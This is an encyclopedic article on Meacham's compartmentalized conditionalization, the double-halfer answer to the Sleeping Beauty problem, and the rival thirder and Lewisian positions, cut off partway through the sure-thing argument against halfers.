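# Compartmentalized conditionalization: Meacham's updating rule and the double-halfer answer to Sleeping Beauty

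## The Sleeping Beauty problem and its three answers

Compartmentalized conditionalization is a rule for revising beliefs about where and when one is. Meacham (2008) proposed it in *Sleeping Beauty and the Dynamics of De Se Beliefs* because the standard Bayesian rule breaks down for such beliefs. He defended it through the Sleeping Beauty problem, a puzzle about a woman who wakes up without knowing what day it is and must judge how likely it is that a coin landed heads. Philosophers have argued over the puzzle since 2000 without settling it. Two answers dominated the early debate, and Meacham's rule yields another that neither side had considered. On this answer, Beauty should give heads a probability of one half when she wakes, and still one half when she learns that it is Monday.

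### The experiment

On Sunday, researchers tell Beauty, who is perfectly rational, what they are about to do. They will put her to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they will wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they will wake her on Monday, give her a drug that erases her memory of that waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. The two wakings feel exactly alike, so when Beauty wakes she cannot tell which day it is.

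How confident should she be, when she wakes, that the coin landed heads? How confident should she be if the researchers then tell her it is Monday?

Elga (2000), in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*, brought the case to philosophers' attention. He credits the name to Robert Stalnaker, who had learned of such examples from unpublished work by Arnold Zuboff. Game theorists had already discussed similar problems. In some versions the researchers toss the coin only on Monday night, and in some they erase Beauty's memory only after tails. Most authors have treated these differences as unimportant, though the one about memory has recently turned out to matter.

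### Worlds and positions in them

A credence is a degree of belief, given as a number from 0 to 1. Nobody disputes that Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/2 on Sunday. The usual justification is David Lewis's Principal Principle, under which credence should match the known objective chance unless one has evidence that bears on the outcome in some other way. Lewis called such evidence inadmissible. An example would be a reliable oracle's report of how tomorrow's toss will land.

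A possible world is a complete way things might be. A *de dicto* belief, such as the belief that the coin landed heads, is about which possible world one is in. Beauty could know exactly which possible world she is in and still not know what day it is, because a world where the coin lands tails contains both her Monday waking and her Tuesday waking. Lewis introduced centered worlds to represent this kind of uncertainty. A centered world is a possible world together with a person and a time in it, so it fixes both what the world is like and where one is in it. "Today is Monday" is true at some centered worlds and false at others within the same possible world, so the belief that today is Monday is called *de se*, or self-locating.

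Meacham, like several writers before him, shows why Bayesian theory cannot accommodate self-locating beliefs by replacing worlds with centered worlds and changing little else, as Lewis thought in 1979 it could. Under conditionalization, the standard rule for updating credences, one sets the credence of every possibility the evidence excludes to zero, then scales up the remaining credences so that they sum to 1 and keep their ratios. An excluded possibility never regains credence under this rule, so any certainty is permanent.

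Suppose someone is watching a clock that she knows is accurate. At 9:00 she is certain that it is 9:00, so she has credence only in centered worlds located at that time. When the clock reads 9:01, she should move all her credence to centered worlds at 9:01. But those worlds had credence zero, and conditionalization only rescales credences, so it cannot raise them above zero. Taken literally, it would keep her certain forever that it is 9:00. Self-locating beliefs therefore need a different updating rule, and rules that agree about the clock can still disagree about Sleeping Beauty.

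### Elga: one third, then one half

Elga distinguishes three situations in which Beauty might find herself on waking: heads and Monday (H1), tails and Monday (T1), and tails and Tuesday (T2). If she learned that the coin had landed tails, she would know that she was in T1 or T2. These are two positions in one world that feel the same from the inside, so she should think them equally likely, and it follows that P(T1) = P(T2). This reasoning uses Elga's indifference principle, that credence in a world should be split equally among the indistinguishable positions one might occupy in it. He later defended the principle in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004), which argues that a villain who learns that someone has made a duplicate of him should think it as likely as not that he is the duplicate.

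Suppose instead that she learned that it was Monday. The researchers do not need the result of the toss until Monday night, so they could toss the coin then, and Elga argues that the timing should not affect her credence. Beauty would then be considering a fair coin that had not yet been tossed, so her credence in heads should be 1/2, which gives P(H1) = P(T1). All three credences are therefore equal and sum to 1, so each is 1/3. This matches the frequency of heads wakings, since about a third of all wakings over many runs of the experiment would follow heads.

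On this answer, Beauty's credence in heads falls from 1/2 to 1/3 between Sunday and Monday, which is strange because she has forgotten nothing and always knew that she would wake. Elga accepts this change. He explains that her credence on waking is a weighted average of 1/2 (her credence in heads if it is Monday) and 0 (if it is Tuesday), whereas on Sunday her position in time had no bearing on the coin. He also accepts that the answer conflicts with Bas van Fraassen's Reflection principle, which says that present credence should agree with the credence one expects to have later. On Sunday Beauty knows that she will wake with credence 1/3 in heads, but her credence is still 1/2.

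Bostrom (2007), in *Sleeping beauty and self-location*, considers a more extreme version in which tails leads to a million further wakings after Monday instead of one. By Elga's reasoning, Beauty should now wake with a credence in heads of 1/1,000,002, based only on the fact that she is awake.

### Lewis: one half, then two thirds

David Lewis replied to Elga in 2001. He agreed about indifference and about conditionalizing on the news that it is Monday, and started from the other end. Only new and relevant evidence can change a credence. Beauty knew on Sunday that she would wake, so waking tells her nothing relevant to the coin, and her credence in heads should stay at 1/2. Indifference then splits the other half equally between T1 and T2. When she learns that it is Monday, T2 drops out and she rescales:

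P(heads | Monday) = (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3.

On Lewis's view, when Beauty is told that it is Monday, she should be twice as confident of heads as of tails, even if the researchers have yet to toss the coin. Lewis did not think this breached the Principal Principle, because he took the announcement to give Beauty inadmissible evidence about the future, "namely that she is not now in it". Bostrom objects that one could equally say that waking gives her evidence that she is now in the experiment, and that Lewis offers no reason to count one and dismiss the other. The objection is fair, because Lewis's whole argument depends on the premise that waking is irrelevant. His answer also conflicts with Reflection if Beauty knows on Sunday that the announcement is coming, since she then foresees that her credence in heads will be 2/3.

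Bostrom's extreme cases also count against Lewis's answer. With a million extra wakings on tails, a Lewisian who learns that it is Monday should be almost certain that a fair coin will land heads. In Bostrom's betting version, Beauty wins $1,000 if ten tosses all come up heads and loses $100,000 otherwise, and she will wake on a million further days only if she loses. The chance of ten heads is less than one in a thousand. Yet on Lewis's reasoning, once Beauty knows that it is the first Monday, she should have a credence of about 99.8 percent in ten heads and take the bet, for an expected gain of roughly $798.

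### The double-halfer: one half both times

The double-halfer accepts both Lewis's view of the waking and Elga's view of the Monday announcement, each of which has considerable appeal. On this account, the coin is fair and Beauty learns nothing that bears on it, either when she wakes or when she is told it is Monday. Her credence in heads is therefore 1/2 on Sunday, on waking and after the announcement, which also satisfies Reflection.

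| | Heads, Monday | Tails, Monday | Tails, Tuesday | Heads, after learning that it is Monday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thirder | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Lewisian halfer | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| Double-halfer | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

Betting gives the double-halfer answer some support. In *Beauty, Odds, and Credence*, Yamada considers a one-dollar bet on heads that a bookie offers at every waking. Beauty loses twice after tails, so to break even in the long run she needs a two-dollar profit when she wins. If the bookie offers the bet only after she has learned that it is Monday, even odds are fair. A double-halfer who calculates over the whole week gets both figures right. A Lewisian gets the Monday bet wrong, and a thirder who calculates by the week would demand a four-dollar profit on the repeated bet. Thirders can get the right figure by counting only what each single bet causes,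 though Yamada replies that they are then no longer entitled to appeal to long-run results. How much this proves depends on whether bets should be evaluated by the week or one at a time, which is a question about decision as much as about belief.

As the table shows, double-halfing seems to violate conditionalization. The two kinds of halfer have identical credences on waking, and those credences make heads 2/3 likely conditional on its being Monday. Yet when the double-halfer learns that it is Monday, her credence in heads stays at 1/2. Suppose a ticket pays a dollar if the coin landed heads, with a refund if today is not Monday. If she prices the ticket by her credences, it is worth about 67 cents to her just before she learns that it is Monday and 50 cents just after.

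Peter J. Lewis (2010), in *Credence and self-location*, describes the debate as one about which cherished principle to sacrifice. On his account, thirders give up or modify conditionalization and Reflection, while halfers do the same to the Principal Principle. A double-halfer keeps the Principal Principle and Reflection and has to explain where conditionalization goes wrong. Meacham answers with a rule that settles credence in worlds before dividing it among positions. Others have reached the same credences in different ways.

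### Other routes to the same numbers

Bostrom denies that Beauty breaks conditionalization. He divides her life into short stretches, which he calls agent-parts. The Beauty who has just woken on Monday is one agent-part, and the Beauty who has heard the announcement is another. The later one knows "I am an agent-part that knows it is Monday". The earlier one gave that proposition credence zero, since she knew that she had not yet heard. A probability conditional on something with credence zero is undefined, so conditionalization never required Beauty to adopt a credence of 2/3. The 2/3 is the earlier agent-part's credence in heads conditional on a different proposition, "it is Monday and I have not been told".

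This removes the formal contradiction, but it applies to all evidence, because the person who has learned something is always a later agent-part than the one who had not. Bostrom says the shift is harmless in ordinary cases and matters in special ones like Beauty's. His test for harmlessness is whether the old conditional credence equals the correct new one, so applying the test requires already knowing the correct new credence. His model also makes Beauty's waking credence depend on how many times the researchers run the experiment: 1/2 for one run, 5/12 for two, and close to 1/3 for thousands. He regards this as a merit because it fits the long-run frequencies.

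Terence Horgan, a thirder, had Beauty begin with four possibilities, including heads and Tuesday, which she then rules out by updating on "I am awake now". Joel Pust objects in *Sleeping beauty, evidential support and indexical knowledge* (2013) that a probability of this kind is a rational degree of belief in some possible situation, and that Beauty's probability for "I am awake now" is necessarily 1, so she cannot update on it. More generally, Pust holds that nobody can conditionalize on essentially indexical evidence, which can only be expressed with words such as "now". If so, "today is Monday" cannot raise the probability of heads to 2/3 either.

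Cozic, in *Imaging and Sleeping Beauty*, replaces conditionalization with imaging. When a possibility is ruled out, conditionalization divides its credence among all the remaining possibilities in proportion to their existing credences, whereas imaging moves it to the most similar one. When Beauty learns that it is Monday, she must reassign the 1/4 credence she had in "tails, Tuesday". It naturally goes to "tails, Monday", which is in the same world, so heads and tails each end with credence 1/2.

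Builes, in *Time-Slice Rationality and Self-Locating Belief*, begins further back, from the thesis that what one ought to believe now does not directly depend on what one believed earlier, and that one's other selves count for no more than other people do. He then asks which waking credence in heads, *h*, would be most accurate, scoring inaccuracy by squared distance from the truth. If Beauty wants to minimize her expected *total* inaccuracy, a tails world counts twice, and the quantity to minimize is

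½(1 − h)² + ½(h² + h²),

which is smallest at h = 1/3. If she averages over the wakings in each world, the second bracket shrinks to h² and the best value is 1/2. Earlier writers had left the choice between totals and averages open. Builes closes it with a variant in which the person who wakes on Tuesday is a duplicate and not Beauty. Someone minimizing her own total would now answer 1/2, purely because of a fact about personal identity, which his thesis treats as irrelevant. Averaging gives 1/2 in both cases.

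The demand that Beauty's credence rise after the Monday announcement links her beliefs at two different times. Builes recognizes no basic requirements of that sort, so he drops the demand. His argument rests on his starting thesis, which many Bayesians would reject because they hold that rational belief depends largely on how one updates old credences.

### The dispute over Lewis's answer

Most published positions are thirder, and for years Lewis's answer was considered coherent but hard to believe. Schwarz (2025) recently defended it in *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*. He grants that Beauty's evidence on waking supports heads only to degree 1/3, but denies that she should simply match her credence to that evidence. In his view, an ideal reasoner also carries her earlier beliefs forward. Beauty may be about to lose information, so she should fall back on the way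 of updating that she would expect on Sunday to give her the most accurate beliefs.

If Beauty planned only one step ahead, her best plan would be to wake up certain that it is Monday, with credence 1/2 in heads. But after tails she would be just as certain on Tuesday, and badly wrong. Schwarz therefore counts both tails wakings and averages their accuracy. This gives a weight of 1/2 to the heads waking and 1/4 to each tails waking, which yields Lewis's waking credences. He argues against totalling the accuracy instead by imagining a traveller whom a machine will recreate on one moon or on two, depending on a coin toss. If accuracy were totalled, the best plan would have the traveller wake up thinking two moons more likely than one, with no evidence for it.

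Builes also averages, but he is a double-halfer. He and Schwarz disagree about how Beauty should update when she is told that it is Monday. Builes has her start afresh, with two equally likely worlds and one possible position in each, so her credence in heads is 1/2. Schwarz evaluates the update from her earlier point of view, where the tails world's weight is still divided between Monday and Tuesday, and gets 2/3.

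Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, argues that Lewis's original position is inconsistent. Give Beauty a lucid dream early on Monday and another early on Tuesday, whichever way the coin lands. While dreaming she has no evidence about the coin that she lacked on Sunday, so by Lewis's own principle her credence in heads is 1/2. Some of that half must go to "heads and Tuesday", since she does not know the day. Call the rest, her credence in "heads and Monday", *x*; it is less than 1/2. Then the researchers wake her, which rules out "heads and Tuesday". Conditionalizing, as Lewisians do with the news that it is Monday, she gets

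P(heads) = x / (x + 1/2),

which is below 1/2 for any such *x*. If she thought the two days equally likely and independent of the coin, *x* is 1/4 and the result is 1/3, the thirder's answer.

A Lewisian might reply that the original Beauty does not dream. Ackermans answers that the dream gives her no further evidence about the coin, so it should not alter what she may believe. This answer works against anyone who ties belief to present evidence, but Schwarz refuses to do that, so Ackermans has a separate argument against him. In Schwarz's version of the story, Beauty loses her memory only after tails. In Lewis's version she loses it on Monday night however the coin lands, so after heads she also wakes on Wednesday with no memory of Monday, and that waking enters the average. Schwarz's method then yields 1/3, whereas in Elga's version it yields 3/7. Beauty's credence about Monday therefore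 shifts with what she will remember on Wednesday, which is hard to defend.

Ackermans repairs the method by averaging only over wakings that Beauty cannot tell apart, which restores Lewis's numbers in all three versions. The repaired method's answer drops to about 0.42 if Beauty also gives equal weight to her accuracy after the announcement. This last step is weaker than the others because a Lewisian need not agree to weigh later beliefs that way.

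Ackermans says that none of this refutes double-halfing. A double-halfer who wakes from the dream moves her credence from "heads and Tuesday" to "heads and Monday", within the same world, so her credence in heads stays at 1/2. Ackermans finds that kind of update absurd and compares it to another case. Someone who has no idea which day of June it is watches a coin toss. Heads will kill her at once unless it is June 1. If she survives and conditionalizes, she becomes nearly sure of tails, while an update like the double-halfer's would leave her credence in heads at 1/2. The comparison is a doubtful objection to Meacham, though, because tosses on different dates belong to different possible worlds. Her survival therefore rules out whole worlds, and his rule also makes her nearly sure of tails.

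## Meacham's rule and his case for it

Evidence can rule out a whole possible world, or only some of the positions one might occupy within a world. Under compartmentalized conditionalization, only ruling out a whole world changes one's credences about what the world is like.

### From fixed priors to credences

Meacham's rule and its main rival both start from hypothetical priors, the fixed credences a person ought to have with no evidence. At each moment, a person works out their credences afresh by applying all their current evidence to these priors, instead of adjusting their previous credences. This shared approach solves the problem of the clock, because the centered worlds at 9:01 always had a positive prior and so can gain credence when the clock reads 9:01. It also handles forgetting, because a person who loses the memory that excluded some possibility gives that possibility credence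 again.

The obvious way to apply this to self-locating beliefs is centered conditionalization. Write hp for hypothetical priors, cr for credences, and E for the set of centered worlds compatible with one's evidence. One sets every centered world outside E to zero and rescales all the rest together, so that for each centered world *c* in E

cr(*c*) = hp(*c*) / hp(E),

where hp(E) is the sum of the priors of everything in E. Meacham attributes this rule to both Elga and Lewis, though he grants that neither stated a rule explicitly.

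Compartmentalized conditionalization takes three steps:

1. Set every centered world outside E to zero.
2. Take the possible worlds that still contain at least one centered world in E, and rescale their credences to sum to 1, keeping the ratios between the priors of the worlds.
3. Within each of these worlds, divide its credence among its surviving centered worlds, keeping the ratios between their priors.

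For a surviving world *w* and a surviving centered world *c* in it, this gives

cr(*w*) = hp(*w*) / Σ hp(*w*′)

cr(*c*) = cr(*w*) × hp(*c*) / hp(*w* ∩ E).

The sum runs over all surviving worlds, and hp(*w* ∩ E) is the total prior of the positions in *w* that the evidence allows. The most important term is hp(*w*), the prior of the whole world, including positions that the evidence has excluded. A world that has lost all but one of a thousand positions therefore keeps its full weight, whereas under centered conditionalization it would keep only the prior of the remaining position.

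Suppose worlds A and B each contain two positions, and each of the four positions has a prior of 1/4. Evidence then rules out one of the positions in A. A centered conditionalizer gives each remaining position 1/3, so her credence in A drops from 1/2 to 1/3. Under Meacham's rule, credence in A stays at 1/2, all of it on the one position left there, and the two positions in B keep 1/4 each.

An intermediate draft of Meacham's paper had a simpler third step, which divided each world's credence equally. He dropped it because a person with no evidence should have credences that match her hypothetical priors, which need not be divided equally within a world.

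A simple model of Sleeping Beauty has one heads world and one tails world. On Sunday Beauty has one position in each world and a credence of 1/2 in each, so the two worlds must have equal priors. When she wakes, both worlds still contain a position compatible with her evidence, so heads stays at 1/2. The other 1/2 is divided between "tails, Monday" and "tails, Tuesday" in proportion to their priors. Each gets 1/4 if the priors are equal, or they get 3/8 and 1/8 if Monday's prior is three times Tuesday's. Her credence in heads is 1/2 either way, so the rule does not need Elga's indifference principle to determine it. Learning that it is Monday rules out "tails, Tuesday" but neither world, so heads stays at 1/2 and "tails, Monday" gets the other 1/2.

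### The precursor in computer science

The computer scientists Halpern and Tuttle proposed a very similar rule fifteen years before Meacham, in *Knowledge, probability, and adversaries* (1993). They modeled agents who are uncertain about the state of a system that changes over time. A "run" is one complete history of the system, much like a possible world, and a "point" is a run at a particular time, much like a centered world. An agent who cannot tell which point she is at considers every run that contains at least one point she might be at, and rescales the probabilities of those runs to sum to 1. Halpern and Tuttle did not divide a run's probability among its points, because the description of a problem may not settle how to divide it. Meacham's third step uses priors to make that division.

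Halpern (2004), in *Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered*, applied the model to Beauty and got 1/2. Meacham had posted a first draft of his paper the year before, and in the published version he credits Halpern with defending a similar account. Halpern thinks the puzzle arises because Beauty doesn't know the time, and that her amnesia is incidental. Someone who does not notice time passing, and who will hear that the experiment is over after one round on heads or two on tails, faces the same question without forgetting anything. Halpern also proves that his rule and Elga's agree exactly when every run the agent considers possible contains the same number of points that she cannot tell apart.

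Halpern has his own explanation of the Monday announcement. He distinguishes the probability of heads given that it is Monday from the probability of heads given that Beauty *learns* that it is Monday, and models an experiment in which the researchers only sometimes tell her the day. If they tell her it is Monday, her credence in heads is 1/2. If they do not tell her the day, it is also 1/2, but her credence in heads conditional on its being Monday is 2/3. Elga's argument treats the two conditional probabilities as the same.

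Meacham left arguments from betting and from Reflection outside the scope of his paper and referred readers to Halpern for both. For Reflection, Halpern proves that if agents forget nothing, his rule keeps an agent's present credence in any event within the range of credences she might later have. Elga's rule does not, as Elga accepted.

### The passing of time

In the abstract of his 2005 draft, Meacham bases his case for the rule on the counterintuitive consequences of the other accounts. In the published paper, he puts a different argument first, about how beliefs should stay stable over time.

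Suppose the person watching an accurate clock is undecided between two worlds, A and B, and has one position in each. At 9:00 her credence is 1/2 in each. A minute later she has learned only that a minute has passed, so her credences in A and B should not change. But under centered conditionalization they now depend on the priors of two different centered worlds, A at 9:01 and B at 9:01. If the first has three times the prior of the second, her credence in A jumps to 3/4. On Meacham's rule her credence in each world depends on the prior of the whole world, which has not changed, so her credence in each stays at 1/2.

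A centered conditionalizer can prevent the jump by adding what Meacham calls a Continuity Principle, which requires successive positions to keep the same ratio of priors. She then has to say which later position succeeds which earlier one, and this is hard when people divide, merge or acquire duplicates. Under Meacham's rule, credence in B stays at 1/2 without this principle. If B also contained a duplicate of the clock-watcher, shifting priors could move credence between the two, but the total for B would not change. Adding Elga's indifference principle rules out even that movement.

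Meacham adds that people like us rarely have more than one position in the same world. A person who is unsure whether it is 7:00 or 7:05 usually has one position in each of two worlds. In one world, an hour has passed since she last looked at a clock, and in the other, sixty-five minutes have passed. She would have two positions in the same world only if it contained two states of mind that she could not tell apart.

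Cosmology weakens the claim of rarity. Pittard explains in *Advancing the Boltzmann Brain Skeptical Challenge* that some leading models predict vast numbers of Boltzmann brains, which form by chance in otherwise empty space long after the ordered universe has run down. Many would be physical duplicates of one's own brain. Pittard notes that the field is unsettled, but anyone who takes such models seriously gives some credence to worlds in which she has an enormous number of positions.

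The continuity argument is a modest argument from simplicity. Hypothetical priors are by definition the credences a person *ought* to have, so Elga's followers can say that any priors that change over time were never rational. Dorr's *Some Rational Constraints on Self-Locating Belief* (2008) also starts from fixed priors and adds a symmetry condition that links a person's credences at different times. Meacham accepts that such additions work, but objects that they are contrived and that centered conditionalization needs more of them. He later conceded, in *Unravelling the Tangled Web* (2010), that any rule built on fixed priors constrains beliefs over time only as a side effect of how one sets up the priors and the rule.

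### Many brains

Meacham's other argument is that Elga's and Lewis's accounts lead to absurd beliefs about duplicates. He first sets out the premises Elga needs: centered conditionalization, indifference, a credence of 1/2 on Sunday, and a continuity principle on which Beauty's Monday position succeeds her Sunday one. Elga uses the Principal Principle only to set her Sunday credence, so Meacham thinks it unhelpful to argue, as Lewis did, about whether waking gives Beauty inadmissible evidence. Even if it does not, one of Elga's premises must still be false, and settling the question of admissibility would not show which one.

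Now suppose there are two worlds one might be in. In the stable world S nobody ever duplicates anyone. In the duplicating world D someone keeps building brains in vats, one per unit of time, each in a state that feels exactly like one's own. At time *t* one has a single position in S and *t* + 1 positions in D. Let *k* be the ratio between the prior of one's ordinary, embodied position in D and that of one's position in S. Continuity keeps *k* constant, and indifference gives every brain in D the same prior as the embodied person. Centered conditionalization then yields

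cr(D) = (*t* + 1)*k* / ((*t* + 1)*k* + 1) = (*t* + 1) / (*t* + 1 + 1/*k*).

With *k* = 1/99, one's credence in D is 1% at *t* = 0, 50% at *t* = 98, and 99% at *t* = 9,800. If the builders make a brain every second, the rise to 99% takes less than three hours, and nothing has happened except that time has passed. By then almost all of one's positions in D are in vats, so one should also be about 99% sure of being a brain in a vat.

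Under Meacham's rule, one's credence in D stays at 1%. One's credence in being a brain rises, but it can never exceed that 1%.

A thirder can escape by giving up indifference. If the embodied person always had half of D's share of the prior, however many brains there were, the credence in D would never exceed about 2%. *Against Self-Location* (2024) defends this kind of escape, arguing that rationality does not require indifference. It draws on Bertrand's paradox, in which treating outcomes as equally likely gives conflicting answers depending on how one describes them. Pittard defends the principle against other recent objections. In his view, two positions in one world do not differ in any fact about what that world is like, so considerations that normally favour one theory over another, such as simplicity, cannot favour either position. Giving up indifference would be awkward for Elga,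 since his argument for 1/3 relies on it to establish that P(T1) = P(T2).

### Sadistic scientists

Lewis avoids the many-brains result because he holds that gaining positions in a world does not raise one's credence in it, which Meacham calls the No-Increase Principle. But he still uses centered conditionalization when positions disappear, so losing them lowers one's credence in the world.

Suppose that in D some scientists create *n* brains in states that feel like one's own and then destroy them all. Before they start, the odds of D against S are *k* to 1. When the brains appear, the odds stay the same, and indifference spreads D's share over *n* + 1 positions. When the brains are gone, only one of those positions is left, with 1/(*n* + 1) of the share. So

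cr(D) = 1 / (1 + (*n* + 1)/*k*).

With *k* = 1 and *n* = 99, one's credence in D falls from 1/2 to 1/101. If the scientists repeat the cycle, the odds against D grow another hundredfold, to 10,000 to 1. Meacham gives the example of an enemy who reliably carries out her threats and announces that she will create such brains at midnight and destroy them at one o'clock. If there are enough brains, a follower of Lewis who goes to bed almost certain that she will do it should wake up almost certain that she did not. Even a follower who went along to watch would end up disbelieving it.

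Elga's and Lewis's accounts can move a person's credence about the same coin toss in opposite directions. In Meacham's up-and-down case, nothing happens after heads, but after tails scientists create *n* duplicates every noon and destroy half that number every midnight. Suppose *n* = 2 and she starts out considering heads and tails equally likely. In the tails world, there are two positions she might occupy after the first midnight, three after the second, and so on. Her credence in tails changes as follows.

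| Account | At the start | After 1 day | After 98 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elga | 50% | 67% | 99% |
| Lewis | 50% | 40% | 2% |
| Meacham | 50% | 50% | 50% |

On Elga's account, her credence in tails rises because the total number of positions grows. On Lewis's, it falls because it drops each midnight and is never restored at noon. She knows throughout that the coin was fair, but her credence stays at the 1/2 this suggests only on Meacham's account.

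Meacham gives this advantage over Lewis's account little weight. Most people have almost no credence in worlds where their duplicates keep vanishing, so losing that credence would hardly change what they believe. He concludes that the sceptical arguments give no reason to prefer his account to Lewis's, and bases the choice between them on continuity, Reflection and general plausibility.

### The black and white room

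Meacham also presents a case, suggested to him by David Manley, that counts against his own view. It is the usual experiment, except that after tails Beauty wakes in a black room on Monday and a white room on Tuesday. After heads, she wakes only once, and a second toss determines whether the room is black or white.

Before she opens her eyes, her credence is 1/4 in "heads, black", 1/4 in "heads, white" and 1/2 in tails. Then she sees that the room is black. This rules out the "heads, white" world, but the tails world survives because it contains a waking in a black room. Her new credence in heads is

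(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/2) = 1/3.

The calculation is the same if she sees white, so she knows before she looks that her credence in heads will fall from 1/2 to 1/3 whatever the colour. On Elga's account her credence stays at 1/3 when she sees the colour, and on Lewis's it stays at 1/2. Halpern's proof about Reflection does not apply here, because Beauty forgets the black room before she sees the white one. By 2010 Meacham himself counted this example as evidence against his rule.

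The trouble comes from the second step, which depends only on whether a world contains at least one position with Beauty's present evidence. In *Four Problems about Self-Locating Belief*, Bradley describes an urn with the same structure. If a coin lands tails, the urn holds one large ball and one small one. If it lands heads, the urn holds a single ball whose size depends on another toss. If someone draws a ball at random and it is large, heads and tails remain equally likely, because the chance of drawing a large ball was 1/2 either way. If someone instead searches the urn for a large ball and finds one, tails becomes twice as likely as heads. Beauty has only opened her eyes, but Meacham's rule has her reason as if someone had searched her world for a waking in a black room.

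### Varied brains

The same feature of the rule produces a counterpart to many brains. Suppose a person might have any of *n* distinguishable experiences in the next second. In each normal world she has one of them. In each strange world scientists are about to create *n* brains, one for each experience. Suppose she then tastes chocolate ice cream. This excludes the normal worlds in which she has a different experience, but none of the strange worlds, since each contains a brain with that experience.

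If she starts with 1% credence in the strange worlds and there are 99 equally likely experiences, her credence rises to 50%. With 9,801 experiences, it rises to 99%. These are the same figures as in the many-brains case, with experiences in place of duplicates.

Meacham replies that the example depends on an artificially chosen set of worlds, because every strange world in it is bound to match whatever the person experiences. If she also considered strange worlds that might not match, her experience would exclude many of those too. He concludes that varied brains is a problem only for people who consider an unusual set of possibilities, while many brains would lead people like us to believe we live in a strange world.

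This reply fails because mixing in strange worlds that may not match only delays the result. Suppose worlds containing every experience get only one hundredth of the 1%, and all the other worlds behave like normal ones. After a single experience that had one chance in 9,801, the probability of the all-matching worlds rises from 0.01% to about 50%, and another such experience takes it above 99.9%. Elga's odds in favour of D grow only in proportion to the number of brains, whereas here each new experience multiplies the odds. A defender can give the all-matching worlds a very low prior, but that prior would have to be lower than the prior probability of everything the person has ever experienced.

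Bostrom (2002) points out in *Self-Locating Belief in Big Worlds* that, on the cosmological theories most favoured at the time, the universe is infinite and so big that somebody somewhere makes every possible observation. Anyone who gives those theories some credence already has the set of possibilities that Meacham considers unusual.

If the rule is right, science also becomes difficult. Dorr and Arntzenius (2016), in *Self-locating Priors and Cosmological Measures*, start from the idea that our experimental result seems to count against a theory if, according to the theory, nearly everyone who performs the experiment gets a different result. On one theory of an infinite universe, 99.9% of experimenters might get our result, while on another only 0.1% do. Both theories guarantee that somebody gets it, so on Meacham's rule the experiment doesn't change our relative credences in them.

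## Counterexamples and Meacham's own revision

In the black and white room, Beauty knows before she opens her eyes that whatever she sees will lower her credence in heads. Critics have since found simpler and more damaging cases of the same kind. In 2010, Meacham proposed a different rule, which does not make Beauty a double-halfer.

### Two coins

Conitzer's *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule* (2015) attacks only the first step of Meacham's rule, the step that Briggs had named the Halfer Rule. His argument therefore does not depend on how one divides a world's credence among the positions in it.

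In his example, researchers toss two fair coins on Sunday. Beauty wakes on both Monday and Tuesday, and on Tuesday she has no memory of Monday. She sees the first coin on Monday and the second on Tuesday, but she cannot tell the coins apart. After seeing today's coin, how confident should she be that the two coins match?

Meacham's rule gives Beauty a credence of 1/3 that the coins match, though the answer seems to be 1/2, because one fair coin carries no information about whether another agrees with it. There are four equally likely worlds: HH, HT, TH and TT. If she sees heads, TT is ruled out. Each of the other three worlds contains a waking at which she sees heads, so each gets credence 1/3, and the coins match only in HH. If she sees tails, HH is ruled out and her credence in a match is also 1/3. The researchers then tell her what day it is. If she has seen heads and it is Monday, only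 HH and HT remain, so her credence in a match returns to 1/2. The same happens if it is Tuesday.

Beauty can foresee both changes. Dorr had made a similar complaint in the unpublished *A challenge for halfers* (2005), arguing that if Beauty's credence will drop whatever she sees, "there is no need to bother looking". Conitzer thinks the second change, from 1/3 back to 1/2, is worse because Beauty stays awake throughout and forgets nothing.

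A foreseeable change of credence can be reasonable if it involves a loss of information. In an example by Frank Arntzenius, a traveller goes to Shangri La by the mountains if a coin lands heads and by the sea if it lands tails, and the guardians replace any memory of the sea with a false memory of the mountains. A traveller in the mountains is certain that the coin landed heads. He knows that his credence in heads should fall to 1/2 once he is inside, because he would remember the mountains either way. But he loses information when he enters, whereas Beauty only gains information when she hears what day it is.

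A defender of the rule can explain why it gives Beauty a credence of 1/3 that the two coins match. Someone who learns only that at least one of two coins landed heads should have that credence. Beauty doesn't know which coin she is looking at, so "I see heads on at least one day" is arguably all she has learned about what the world is like. But the rule still requires her to hold a credence that she knows she will give up as soon as she hears the day, whichever day it is.

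Conitzer challenges all halfers with a variant in which the researchers wake Beauty only on days whose coin landed heads. When she wakes, she can exclude TT. He argues that a halfer should then give HH, HT and TH a credence of 1/3 each, since the only reason to favour HH is that it contains more wakings, which is how thirders reason. But when she wakes on a heads day, she learns the same thing about that day's coin in both versions. If it doesn't matter what the researchers do on tails days, the halfer must accept 1/3 in the original example too. A thirder gives HH 1/2 in both versions, because two of the four heads wakings occur in HH.

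A halfer can escape by treating her present waking as a random draw from all her wakings in the actual world. In the original example, a waking drawn from HH is certain to show heads, while one drawn from HT or TH has an even chance of doing so. This gives

P(HH | she sees heads) = (1/4) / (1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8) = 1/2.

In the variant, every waking shows heads, so the three worlds get 1/3 each, as a halfer would want. Conitzer finds this sensible but notes a problem that Pittard had identified. Two participants who share all their information can end up with different credences, and a third person could then profit by trading bets with both.

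Random selection also creates a problem for the double-halfer. In the original Sleeping Beauty experiment, a waking drawn from the heads world is certain to be on Monday, while one drawn from the tails world has only an even chance. If Beauty treats the news that it is Monday as news about a randomly drawn waking, her credence in heads rises to 2/3, as Lewis held, instead of staying at 1/2.

### The sure-thing argument

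In *Too clever by halving*, Button, Rothschild and Spectre (2024) argue that halfers violate a principle that nobody should give up, which they call the Epistemological Sure-Thing Principle. According to this principle, if one would have the same credence in a claim after learning that C is true as after learning that C is false, one should already have that credence.

In their case against halfers, researchers flip a coin twice. If the first flip lands tails, Beauty wakes on both Monday and Tuesday, with the usual memory loss. If it lands heads, she wakes only once, on Monday if the second flip lands heads and on Tuesday if it lands tails. All the wakings feel alike. A halfer should assign credence 1/2 to heads on the first flip, because the second flip only decides which day Beauty sleeps through, and no halfer thinks that matters.

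Now suppose she learns that it is Monday. This rules out the world in which the flips landed heads and then tails, since she would have slept through Monday there. The remaining worlds are "heads, heads", with a prior of 1/4, and tails, with a prior of 1/2. Her credence in heads on the first flip should therefore be

(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/2) = 1/3.

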